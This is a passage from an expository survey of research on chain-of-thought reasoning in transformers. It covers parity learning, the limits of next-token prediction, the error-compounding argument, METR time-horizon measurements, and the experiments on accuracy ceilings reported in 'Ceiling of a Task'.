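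The effect of another discovery is unknown. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the discovery concerns algorithms "currently in use". The agency's chief technology officer would not identify them or say whether the threat involves quantum computers. RSA and Diffie–Hellman are both widely used, so the discovery could affect the first two rows of the table.

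Refuting the exponential time hypothesis does not by itself contradict the assumption about random formulas, because the learning result only requires the random problem to take more than polynomial time.

### Why gradients reveal almost nothing about parity

Gradient methods trained only on answers can fail to learn parity, even when another algorithm can learn it easily. Suppose the answer is the parity of an unknown set of 32 out of 64 input bits. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ such sets. A wrong set gives the right answer on half of all inputs, so it fits 70 random examples with probability 2⁻⁷⁰. The probability that at least one wrong set fits all 70 is below 0.2%.

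Seventy answers therefore almost always determine the set. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination can usually find the set in roughly 64³ ≈ 262,000 operations.

Gradient descent instead starts with some network f and repeatedly adjusts its weights to reduce the average error. If we write the bits as +1 and −1, the parity h is the product of the relevant bits. For half the average squared difference between h and f, the gradient is

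average of (f · ∇f) − average of (h · ∇f)

where ∇f describes how the network's output changes with each weight. Only the second average depends on the target. It measures the correlation between h and ∇f.

Any two different parities are uncorrelated over random inputs, so they act like perpendicular directions, and ∇f cannot correlate strongly with many of them at once. If F² is the average squared length of ∇f, the squared correlations of ∇f with all N possible parities add up to at most F². For a randomly chosen target, the average squared correlation is therefore at most F²/N. The informative part of the gradient then has a typical size of at most F/√N, which is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ F in the example.

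Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic causes relative errors of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which are larger than the signal. Averaging over n examples also leaves random errors on the order of F/√n, so detecting the signal would take about 10¹⁸ examples.

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves a version of this for training on finite samples, when the number of relevant bits grows in proportion to d, the number of input bits. With exponentially many examples, a method that uses polynomially many slightly inaccurate gradients does almost no better than always predicting zero, the midpoint between the two answers. With polynomially many examples, the proof gives only a weaker bound, because different parities are then slightly correlated within the sample.

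The proof lets an adversary choose the small errors in the gradients, but real rounding errors are not adversarial. Kim and Suzuki also point out that stochastic gradient descent can learn parity in polynomial time on some networks. The obstacle applies to methods that use only averaged, slightly inaccurate gradients.

### Learning parity from its steps

Kim and Suzuki prove that a one-layer transformer can learn any such parity in a single gradient update if the training data includes the steps. As in Wies and colleagues' work, these steps combine the relevant bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so 32 relevant bits require 31 tokens.

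Kim and Suzuki fix the feed-forward part in advance so that it turns the average of two tokens into their product. If the tokens are equal, their average is 1 or −1 and the output is 1. If they differ, the average is 0 and the output is −1. The attention scores depend only on position, so training only has to find the two positions to attend to for each new token.

Before training, attention is spread evenly over all earlier tokens. The gradient for a new token then contains the correlations between its correct value and the products of all pairs of earlier tokens. The correlation is 1 for the right pair, whose product always equals the correct value, and usually close to 0 for other pairs. In the example, there are 2,016 possible pairs for the first new token and 4,371 for the last, compared with 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible sets for a learner trained only on answers.

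The gradient for the right positions is on the order of 1/d², and the gradients for other positions are smaller. With slightly more than d² examples, one large update moves nearly all the attention to the right positions, and the error in the final answer approaches zero as d grows.

That result uses teacher forcing. Without it, early mistakes spoil all later tokens during training. Kim and Suzuki solve this with a filter that sets later tokens to zero until the earlier ones contain useful information. The network then learns one level of pairs per update, so 32 relevant bits take five updates.

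They also trained one-layer transformers on 100,000 random 64-bit inputs, using small updates. A model trained only on answers never did better than guessing, and adding layers did not help. A model trained on its own chains without the filter got many steps right but never learned the answer. Models trained with teacher forcing or the filter learned the parity.

### A proof for tasks that need the chain

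A transformer can compute parity without a chain of thought, so Kim and Suzuki's result shows a benefit for learning but not for expressivity. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers trained by gradient descent can also learn to solve NC1-complete problems with a chain of thought. A transformer cannot solve these problems in a single pass unless TC0 = NC1.

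In their task, called LEGO, the input is a list of clauses such as b = g(a), which means that applying action g to the value of a gives the value of b. Given the first value, the model writes out the others one at a time. The cup problem has this form, with rearrangements as the actions. The proof is for a one-layer transformer with softmax attention, a feed-forward part and no position information. Gradient descent trains it on problems of constant length, with the full chain of values written out.

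How well the trained model handles longer problems depends on how the actions affect the values. If the value is the whole row of cups, then for any two rows, exactly one rearrangement turns the first into the second. Huang and colleagues call such actions simply transitive. If the value is the position of a single cup, 24 of the 120 rearrangements move it from position 2 to position 4, and the same is true of any other pair of positions.

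| Type of action | Example with cups | Length solved after training on short problems |
|---|---|---|
| Simply transitive | Tracking the whole row | Up to a fixed power of the maximum length d, with exponent between 0 and 1 |
| Symmetry | Tracking one cup | A constant multiple of the training length |

At each step, the model must attend to the clause with the latest value and the clause with the next action. Attention on other clauses adds errors, and longer texts contain more of these clauses. Training on simply transitive actions concentrates attention sharply on the two relevant clauses. With symmetry actions, the other clauses still get some attention, so the model fails at shorter text lengths.

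The model can overcome this by training on its own output. After learning to solve problems of length 2ᵏ, it writes chains for problems of that length, trains on them, and can then solve problems of length 2ᵏ⁺¹. Reaching length 1,024 takes about ten such rounds. Experiments showed the same pattern. Models trained on a simply transitive task with six rotations handled much longer problems, while models tracking one of five objects did so only after several rounds of self-training.

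These proofs show that training can find suitable weights, at least for small networks and carefully chosen tasks. They still assume that training starts with complete chains, even if only for short problems.

### When few texts show the steps

In the parity task of Tsilivis and colleagues, greedy decoding fails if the fraction p of training texts that show the steps is below 1/3. But training still teaches the model the full chain, which it writes with probability p when it samples its tokens at random. Its sampled answers are then correct with probability

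p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2

because the short answers are guesses. At p = 0.25, this gives 62.5% accuracy for sampled answers and 50% for greedy ones.

Reinforcement learning uses this difference. Each round of training on the model's own correct texts doubles the odds p/(1 − p) of a full chain, and greedy decoding switches to full chains once these odds exceed 1/2.

| Share of texts that show the steps | Rounds needed | Average number of samples per full chain at the start |
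|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 10 |
| 1% | 6 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 13 | 10,000 |
| One in a million | 19 | 1,000,000 |

As p shrinks, the number of rounds grows slowly, but the model needs many more samples to find the first full chains. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the whole process takes polynomial time if p shrinks no faster than some power of 1/d. If only one text in 2⁵⁰ showed the steps, about 50 rounds would be enough, but the model would have to generate about 10¹⁵ texts to find one full chain.

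The theorem covers a series of linear predictors whose inputs include products of certain pairs of tokens, and a reward that checks every step of a full chain. In experiments with transformers, rewarding only a correct final answer usually worked too. But if reinforcement learning began before the model had learned the steps well, its outputs could get longer without becoming more accurate.

Tsilivis and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama 3.2 3B, a Meta language model already trained on a large amount of text. They fine-tuned it on grade-school math problems, only 5% of which came with worked solutions. During fine-tuning, its accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained on solutions to all the problems, but reinforcement learning soon raised it to that level. It then improved further, writing solutions unlike those in the fine-tuning data, probably by drawing on its earlier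 training.

### Asking for the steps where they help

A learner can also combine many answers with a few chains if it may choose which chains to see. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* proves this using boosting, a method that combines many weak predictors into an accurate one:

1. The learner starts with a large set of questions and answers.
2. It selects a small batch of questions and asks for their chains.
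3. It fits a predictor to these chains and checks it against all the answers.
4. It gives more weight to the questions that the predictor got wrong, and selects the next batch accordingly.
5. After several rounds, the predictors vote on the final answer.

The number of chains per round doesn't depend on the target error ε. For a linear predictor with 100 weights, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, reducing the error from 1% to 0.01% raises the number of answers needed from about a million to about 100 million. The number of chains per round stays at about 10,000, and the number of rounds rises by only about a third. Different rounds can use chains from different predictors, as long as all the chains within a round come from the same one. It is an open question whether a learner could do as well without choosing the questions based on earlier rounds.

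### What this means for ordinary text

Ordinary text contains many results and few of the steps behind them. A scientific paper may report a number without the full calculation, and a published proof usually omits the failed attempts. The hardness theorem implies that no efficient method can recover every kind of hidden computation from such results, no matter how much text there is. But the theorem describes the worst case, and a model can often learn simple facts and short computations directly.

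Partial solutions may help, but each skipped level makes the remaining steps harder to learn. In the parity example, if the text combines four bits at a time instead of two, an early step has 635,376 possibilities instead of 2,016. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* lists chains with missing steps as a problem for future work.

Tsilivis and colleagues assume that complete demonstrations appear on the internet, but rarely, an assumption they consider natural. Their proof covers only parity so far, but they expect it to extend to other hard functions. If they are right, answers without steps are still useful in training, because a model can check its own attempts against them.

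Even correct chains can be hard to learn from when they come from different predictors, as in text from many authors. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* proves this with a carefully chosen pair of predictors. The first predictor's chain adds no information beyond the answer when the answer is 0, and the same is true of the second's when the answer is 1. If each predictor produces only those chains, every chain in the data is correct, but a learner could have reconstructed it from the answer alone. The paper also proves that learning can be hard when several predictors produce chains for random inputs and the data doesn't show which predictor produced each chain.

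## Which limits come from generating one token at a time?

A fixed-depth transformer can do only shallow computation in a single pass. This limit comes from the network, and writing out intermediate steps removes it. Other limits could remain no matter how powerful the network is, because they come from committing to each token before generating the next, or from learning one token at a time.

In principle, the token-by-token form excludes nothing. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of any text is a product of next-token probabilities:

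p(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ given x₁) × p(x₃ given x₁ and x₂) × …

A predictor with the right probabilities therefore reproduces any distribution of texts exactly. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) calls this arguably the most tempting defense of next-token prediction. But the right probabilities may be infeasible to compute, training may not find them, and small errors may add up over a long text.

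### A formula followed by its solution

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, proved that next-token probabilities can be infeasible to compute even when a complete text is easy to check. Their texts consist of a logical formula followed by a row of bits that makes it true. One example is the formula

(A₁ OR NOT A₂ OR A₃) AND (A₁ OR NOT A₄)

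followed by 1101, which makes A₁, A₂ and A₄ true and A₃ false. To check the text, we only have to substitute these values. In the distribution that Lin and colleagues define, all solutions of a given formula are equally likely.

After reading the formula, a predictor must give the probability that the first bit is 1. If A₁ is true, both brackets hold, so all 8 settings of the other variables work. If A₁ is false, A₄ must be false, and three settings of A₂ and A₃ work. The formula therefore has 11 solutions, and the first bit is 1 with probability 8/11. Once the first bit is 1, each later bit is 1 with probability 1/2. The solution 1101 gets probability 8/11 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/11, which is correct because the 11 solutions are equally likely.

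With four variables there are only 16 settings to check, but with 100 there are about 10³⁰. A cleverer method might avoid checking them all, but even a rough estimate of the next-token probability would reveal whether a formula φ has any solution. To see why, put a new variable B in front of the others and build a formula that holds in two cases: either B is true and φ holds, or B and all the other variables are false. If φ has k solutions, the new formula has k + 1, and k of them start with a 1. The probability that the first bit is 1 is therefore

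k/(k + 1)

This is 0 if φ has no solution and at least 1/2 if it has one. A predictor that could tell these cases apart for every formula would solve satisfiability, which is NP-complete.

The theorem assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly, meaning that no family of polynomial-size circuits solves satisfiability. The stronger assumption is necessary, rather than just P ≠ NP, because trained weights can store information that took a very long time to find. Lin and colleagues let the number of weights grow polynomially with the length of the text and allow any method of choosing them, so more data or longer training would not overcome the limit. If the assumption were false, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that extends NP, would collapse to its second level. As with the learning results, the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis doesn't contradict this assumption.

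The theorem covers every next-token function that runs in polynomial time, including networks far stronger than a fixed-depth transformer. It also covers models that give every text a nonzero probability, as real language models do. Such a model must sometimes give a formula paired with a wrong solution at least as much probability as some other formula paired with a correct one. Lin and colleagues also construct a distribution for which no such model can estimate the nonzero next-token probabilities to within any constant factor, even using random bits.

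These are worst-case results, and many formulas are easy to solve. Lin and colleagues don't know whether most easily checked sets of texts cause the same difficulty or only specially constructed ones do.

### What hidden tokens repair

An energy-based model instead gives each complete text a score, and the scores don't have to add up to 1. It can substitute the bits into the formula and give the text a score of zero if they don't satisfy it. However, generating text from the model requires searching for high-scoring texts, and turning a score into a probability requires summing the scores of all possible texts.

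A second alternative keeps the token-by-token form but lets the predictor write hidden tokens, which a simple program deletes afterward. To generate formulas that have a solution, the predictor first writes a string of hidden bits. It then writes the formula one bracket at a time, including in each bracket at least one condition that the hidden bits satisfy. Every step is easy, and the visible texts are exactly the formulas of this type that have a solution, which form an NP-complete set. The predictor could also copy the hidden bits to the end, so that each formula is followed by a solution.

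This works because the predictor chooses the solution before the problem. If a user supplies the formula, the predictor has to find a solution. A polynomially long chain of thought is not enough for the hardest formulas, because generating it still takes only polynomial time. The predictor could write out and check every setting of the variables, but 50 variables have about 10¹⁵ settings. Hidden tokens that come after all the visible ones add no power.

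Hidden tokens also make the probability of a visible formula hard to compute, because it is a sum over all the hidden rows that could have led to the formula, and there may be exponentially many. The table below, adapted from one in the paper, compares the options.

| Type of model | Polynomially many weights | Easy to score a text | Easy to generate a text | Sets of texts it can produce exactly |
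|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary next-token predictor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some but not all sets in P |
| Energy-based model | Yes | Yes | No | All sets in P |
| Next-token predictor with hidden tokens | Yes | No | Yes | All sets in NP |
| Lookup table | No | Yes | Yes | Any set |

Lin and colleagues also experimented on real text, multiplying a trained next-token model's probability for each text by a learned correction that depends on the whole text. This improved predictions slightly but significantly for two kinds of network on three data sets. In pilot experiments, energy-based models that did not include a next-token model did worse than comparable next-token models.

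### Chains as part of a distribution

Most theorems about chains of thought concern a predictor that accepts or rejects an input. A language model instead defines a probability distribution over texts, so Nowak, Svete and colleagues (2024) call it a "category error" to compare language models with machines that accept or reject inputs, in *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They treat the chain as hidden tokens, so the probability of a visible text is the sum of the probabilities of all the longer texts that become it when the chain is deleted.

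A small example shows why a chain can help even with a very simple distribution. Suppose a hidden coin toss selects one of two sources, A or B. At each step, source A outputs the letter "a" with probability 0.9 and source B does so with probability 0.5; otherwise, the source stops. For someone who sees only the letters, each new "a" makes source A more likely. The probability that an "a" comes next is therefore 0.70 at the start, 0.757 after one letter and 0.806 after two, and it keeps rising toward 0.9 but never reaches it.

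A predictor without a chain must therefore produce infinitely many different probabilities, which is impossible with finite memory. But if the predictor first writes A or B as a hidden token, it needs only the two probabilities 0.9 and 0.5. After the hidden tokens are deleted, the texts have exactly the right distribution.

Nowak and colleagues prove a general version for recurrent networks with constant precision. Without a chain of thought, these networks can represent only the distributions of finite automata whose state is determined by the visible text. A chain lets them represent the distribution of every finite automaton that makes random choices. A constant-precision transformer with a chain can also represent all of these, and it doesn't need attention, because the latest token contains the automaton's state.

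Nowak and colleagues prove that, with unlimited precision, transformers with chains of thought represent the same distributions as probabilistic Turing machines, which choose their steps at random. The precision has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. This result doesn't contradict Lin and colleagues, who allow only polynomially many hidden tokens. Nowak and colleagues set no limit, so a predictor may try every setting of a formula's variables before it writes the first visible bit. Their proof omits layer normalization, and they don't claim that training would find the required weights.

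### A path that must be planned from the end

Even if the right next-token probabilities are easy to compute, training may not find them. Bachmann and Nagarajan showed this with a star-shaped graph, in which several arms lead out from a central start. The model receives a list of the graph's connections in random order, along with the start and a goal at the end of one arm, and must write the path from the start to the goal.

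For example, suppose the two arms are 7 → 3 → 12 → 5 and 7 → 9 → 4 → 8, the start is 7 and the goal is 8. The correct answer is 7, 9, 4, 8. A simple way to find it is to work backward from the goal. Only 4 leads to 8, only 9 leads to 4, and the start leads to 9.

Teacher forcing supplies the correct earlier tokens, which makes most of the path very easy:

| Token to predict | Earlier part of the answer | Easiest way to predict it |
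|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | Work backward from the goal through 4 |
| 4 | 7, 9 | Find the connection that starts at 9 |
| 8 | 7, 9, 4 | Find the connection that starts at 4 |

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup in the last two rows the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues. Once the model has learned the lookup, it predicts these tokens perfectly, so they no longer help it learn the backward solution. Only the first node after the start still requires that solution.

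That single token gives very little guidance. Suppose the backward solution has l steps and the network could use any of c operations for each. There are cˡ possible combinations, or 100,000 for c = 10 and l = 5. If one step is wrong, the result is usually an unrelated node, so a partly correct combination looks no better than a completely wrong one. Under these assumptions, learning the first node takes time exponential in l.

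The steps for finding the first node would be the path backward from the goal, but the training text doesn't show that path first, so learning the first node amounts to answer-only training. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that their result therefore doesn't contradict Malach's universality theorem, which requires each training text to show the steps before the answer.

The experiments used small transformers, the pretrained model GPT-2 large and a Mamba network, which processes text without attention. Each one used 200,000 graphs of the same shape with different node labels, and training continued until the models fit all of them perfectly. On new graphs of that shape, the models chose the correct arm about as often as random guessing would, or about 50% of the time with two arms and 10% with ten.

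To check the explanation, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the models a random first node and let them continue from there. The models almost always followed the chosen arm to its end, even when it led away from the goal, except on graphs with many arms, where training was difficult. They had learned to follow an arm but not to choose the one that leads to the goal. More training graphs might not help, because the lookup works on every graph.

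### Other orders and several tokens at once

The simplest remedy is to reverse the answer. If the model writes 8, 4, 9, 7, each token follows from the one before it by a single lookup. Even networks trained from scratch learned the task in this order. Earlier researchers had used the same method for addition, where the first digit of the sum can depend on every digit of the inputs. In 4,567 + 5,433 = 10,000, carries pass through all four columns, so a model that starts with the last digit has a much easier task at each step.

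Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained models to predict all the answer tokens at once. They replaced the correct earlier tokens in the input with copies of one dummy token, so the lookup was no longer possible and the model had to work out the whole path from the graph. In most settings the models couldn't even fit the training graphs, but in some settings with easier graphs they learned to solve new graphs. The successful models learned the later nodes first, which suggests that they had found the backward solution on their own.

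Later papers on the star task also attribute the problem to training. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that predicting all the tokens together did not work consistently, but treats its partial success as further evidence against teacher forcing. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) points out that decoder-only transformers, the usual kind for language models, can express the solution, and also attributes the failure to the lookup.

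The failure therefore depends on the training format. A text that showed the backward path first and then the forward path would contain only easy predictions, and a model trained on it could still generate one token at a time. Ordinary texts often omit such planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture, but have not tested, that a model trained on novels might learn to write resolutions that follow from the plot so far without learning to plan the backstory that makes a good resolution possible.

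### Does accuracy fall exponentially with length?

A more famous objection concerns what happens after training. Suppose each token is wrong with probability e. The probability that a text of T tokens contains no error is then

(1 − e)ᵀ

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this formula to argue that autoregressive language models are doomed. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he repeated that conclusion in September 2025 and proposed an architecture called JEPA instead.

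| Error rate per token | No error in 1,000 tokens | No error in 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 36.8% | 0.0045% |
| 0.01% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.001% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

With e = 0.001, about one text in 22,000 would reach 10,000 tokens without an error. Dividing the error rate by ten lets the model write ten times as much text with the same chance of avoiding errors. The formula therefore sets no fixed maximum length, although the chance of an error-free text falls steeply with length at any fixed error rate.

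The formula needs two premises. The first, usually called independence, is that the next token is wrong with probability e, however many correct tokens precede it. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman. The second is that errors are irrecoverable, so one wrong token ruins the whole text. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra and examines whether real systems satisfy these premises.

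Errors are not independent if they cluster in certain texts. For example, a predictor that simulates a Turing machine might have learned one row of the transition table incorrectly. If only 1% of inputs use that row, and a tenth of the tokens are wrong for those inputs, the average error rate per token is 0.1%, but 99% of chains contain no errors, even at 10,000 tokens.

Errors may also cluster within a text. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a small number of key tokens determine whether a long text holds together. With k key tokens among n, it replaces LeCun's formula with

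(1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and for all others. This helps less than it may seem to. Suppose 10,000 tokens contain ten errors on average, all of them among 100 key tokens. Then e_key is 0.1, and the probability of no error is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, slightly worse than with evenly spread errors. Long texts become more reliable only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length, or if errors elsewhere are harmless.

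### Errors that a model can repair

Recovery changes the result much more. Suppose a model makes a new error with probability 0.1% at each token, but once there is an error, it finds and repairs it with probability 1% at each later token. In the long run, the share of the time that the text contains no unrepaired error is

0.01/(0.01 + 0.001) ≈ 91%

This share stays the same however long the text gets. A next-token predictor can correct a wrong token in later text, though it can't delete it. For many tasks, only the final answer has to be right.

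A separate program can also check the text and discard faulty parts, as Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest. If e = 0.001 and a 10,000-token text is divided into 100 segments of 100 tokens, each segment is correct with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%. If the model rewrites each faulty segment until a perfect checker finds no error, it needs about 1.1 attempts per segment on average, or roughly 11,050 tokens in all, to produce an error-free text. If the checker misses 1% of faulty segments, the whole text is still correct about 90% of the time.

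Checking is harder when a mistake shows up only much later. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) presents a version of the compounding argument in which errors add up and a text fails when their total exceeds a fixed limit. It counts only errors after which the text can no longer reach the intended meaning. For such errors, it is reasonable to model the probability of success as decaying with length. The paper adds that a checker's value depends on whether it can test each part of the text against the part it depends on.

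*Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) explains that an energy-based model avoids compounding errors because it scores the whole text at once, but that its probabilities are infeasible to compute. Another approach combines a next-token model, which generates candidate texts with little compute, with a checker that evaluates pieces larger than a single token.

### Long tasks in 2025 and 2026

The best-known measurements of performance on long tasks come from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. In a METR paper, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026) reported that public models had horizons of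 up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The increase from 50 minutes to 27 hours is a factor of about 32, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks. If success fell exponentially with length, errors per minute of human work must have fallen by the same factor in 20 months. For runs of 100,000 tokens to succeed half the time, fatal errors could occur at most about once per 144,000 tokens on average. Next-token predictors have therefore not reached an early limit on task length, either because they make fewer errors or because they repair more of them.

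Longer horizons alone don't show how success rates fall as tasks get longer. If the error rate is constant, a model with a 27-hour horizon should succeed on 80% of 8.7-hour tasks but only one in a thousand 270-hour tasks. METR's fitted curve can't test this directly because its shape is assumed. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, and for very long tasks this curve falls much more slowly than an exponential.

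*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the variation between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed the assumption about how difficulty depends on human time, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI barely changed across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. If errors came at a constant rate per minute, a model that succeeded on 95% of 2-minute tasks would succeed on only 46% of 30-minute ones, so the result is evidence against a constant error rate, at least between 2 and 30 minutes.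 This is only an indirect test of LeCun's formula, because a task that takes people 15 times as long doesn't necessarily take a model 15 times as many tokens.

Performance on everyday work is worse than these horizons suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

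Such failures can occur without errors accumulating token by token. A model that misinterprets a task at the start can carry out every later step correctly and still fail, like the star-graph models that chose the wrong arm and followed it without error to the end.

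## Do trained models behave as the theorems predict?

Trained models stay within the theorems' limits but often achieve much less than the theorems allow. Small transformers fail at long serial tasks without a chain of thought but can learn them with one. Large language models can solve many short problems without a chain of thought, which is consistent with the theorems.

### Four tasks with and without a chain

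Li and colleagues trained small transformers on four tasks, of which only the first is known to be in TC0.

| Task | Chain | Difficulty in a single pass |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a list of numbers modulo 7 | The sum so far | Easy, because the task is in TC0 |
| Combining rearrangements of five objects | The combined rearrangement so far | NC1-complete |
| Squaring a number repeatedly modulo a prime | The result of each squaring | Conjectured to need one squaring after another |
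| Evaluating a circuit | Each gate's type, inputs and output | P-complete |

In the squaring task, each number is the square of the previous one modulo a prime. Starting from 3 with the prime 101, the chain is 9, 81, 97, 16. Cryptographers conjecture that parallel computers can't compute such a chain much faster than one squaring at a time, but the conjecture concerns larger moduli of a special form, so it doesn't strictly cover the primes below 1,000 in the experiment.

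A chain of thought could help only because it gives the model more information during training. Li and colleagues therefore added a "hint" setting, in which the model learned to predict the same intermediate results at the input positions but still had to answer in one pass. All the models used vectors of 512 numbers and trained for up to a million updates on fresh examples.

On modular addition, shallow models with hints did well at moderate lengths, and the chain helped mainly with long inputs. On the other three tasks the chain helped far more, especially in shallow networks. Without it, accuracy on rearrangements was usually about 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. With a chain, even a one-layer transformer could do repeated squaring.

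The theory predicts this pattern. But a model without a chain might also fail because training didn't find weights that would solve the task, and hints make this less likely without ruling it out. A sharper test needs a task for which we know the best accuracy any single pass could reach.

### The ceiling of a task

*Ceiling of a Task* defines the ceiling as the highest accuracy that any TC0 circuit of a given depth and size can reach on random inputs of length n. No procedure that runs a transformer a constant number of times can beat the ceiling. Each pass is a constant-depth circuit, and so is sampling a token, which only requires adding up probabilities and comparing the totals with a random number. A constant number of these circuits connected together is still a constant-depth circuit. Three theorems follow, and they hold however the model was trained.

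The necessity theorem applies when we replace a finished chain with text that doesn't depend on it, such as dots or a copy of the question. The model's accuracy is then at most the ceiling, because the original chain no longer affects the answer and we could have skipped writing it. That leaves only two shallow steps, producing the replacement and running one pass to get the answer.

The depth theorem covers replacements that resemble the real chain. Suppose a constant-depth circuit writes imitation chains. Let η be the average total variation distance between its chains and the model's, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of chains. Using the imitations changes the model's accuracy by at most η, and by the necessity theorem the resulting accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. Therefore

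accuracy − ceiling ≤ η.

If a model is 80% accurate on a task with a ceiling of 1/60, η is at least 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. No shallow computation can then generate chains close to the model's, so the tokens in those chains must depend on earlier ones over a number of rounds that grows with the input.

The locality theorem concerns the final step, in which the model produces its answer in one pass. A constant-depth circuit can therefore compute that answer from the question and the finished chain, so the chain must already include any work that needs more depth.

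### Group problems with known ceilings

The accuracy ceiling is known for some versions of the cup problem. One version uses only the group A5, the 60 rearrangements of five cups that can be made with an even number of swaps. If TC0 differs from NC1, the ceiling for this version is 1/60, the accuracy of guessing, plus an amount that shrinks to zero as lists get longer.

The proof relies on a way to turn any list g₁, …, gₙ into a random one. We pick random rearrangements h₀, …, hₙ and replace each gᵢ with hᵢ₋₁⁻¹gᵢhᵢ, where h⁻¹ undoes h. When we combine the new list, neighboring terms cancel and leave h₀⁻¹yhₙ, where y is the original answer. Since we know h₀ and hₙ, we can recover y. If a circuit did slightly better than guessing on random lists, we could therefore use it to solve any list, by running it on many randomized copies and comparing the pattern of results with its known pattern of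 errors.

When all 120 rearrangements are allowed, a shallow circuit can do better than guessing. It counts the rearrangements that amount to an odd number of swaps. This count determines whether the answer is odd or even, which leaves 60 candidates.

The researchers trained four-layer transformers to answer in a single pass. During training, the models also had to predict the combined result so far at every position. The table gives their accuracy on lists of 128 elements.

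| Group | Guessing | Ceiling | Accuracy without a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions on a 60-hour clock | 1/60 | 1 | About 1 |
| Even rearrangements of four cups, plus a five-hour clock | 1/60 | 1 | About 1/4 |
| All rearrangements of five cups | 1/120 | 1/60 | About 1/60 |
| Even rearrangements of five cups (A5) | 1/60 | 1/60 | About 1/60 |

No model exceeded its theoretical limit. As expected, deeper networks could track longer lists of rearrangements on A5. Networks with two layers could follow about 8 rearrangements, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110.

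Models trained to write the result after every rearrangement solved A5 perfectly at all lengths up to 128. When the researchers replaced these intermediate results with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. After further training with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, models reached 71% to 80% on lists of 32 when they wrote intermediate results, but stayed at chance when they didn't.

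The erasing experiment is weaker evidence than these close matches make it seem. Models that had learned to use a chain also fell to chance on the 60-hour clock, where the ceiling is 1. They had never learned to answer without a chain, so they would have failed whether or not the task required one. The models trained to answer in one pass are a better test of the ceiling.

### Erasing and shuffling the reasoning of larger models

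*Ceiling of a Task* also tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on the A5 problem, presented as an object turning between 60 named orientations. The prompt included the result of every relevant rotation. With a chain of up to 2,048 tokens, the largest model solved 62% of lists with four rotations, 29% with eight and 4% with sixteen. With filler in place of the chain, every model scored 3% or less.

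The decline in accuracy on longer lists probably reflects mistakes or the token limit, since the models worked through all these problems one step at a time. The paper presents the decline as consistent with the depth theorem, but accuracy declined just as much on the 60-hour clock, which a shallow circuit can solve.

Further experiments used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American high-school contest. The four models had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Each model wrote its reasoning as usual. The researchers then edited the reasoning and made the model answer immediately.

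Replacing the reasoning with filler reduced accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points. The largest model lost 82 points on AIME 2024 and 69 on AIME 2025. Without their reasoning, the models still solved 13% to 33% of MATH-500, and the largest model solved the most.

The ceiling on one-pass accuracy for these benchmarks is unknown. The necessity theorem shows only that it is at least the accuracy that remains after erasing. Another model, or the same model trained differently, might solve many more of the problems in one pass.

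The models' accuracy after truncation closely followed how often the answer had already appeared. The figures below are for the largest model on AIME 2024.

| Share of the reasoning kept | Answer already stated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15.8% | 13.3% |
| 50% | 38.3% | 33.3% |
| 75% | 68.3% | 60.0% |

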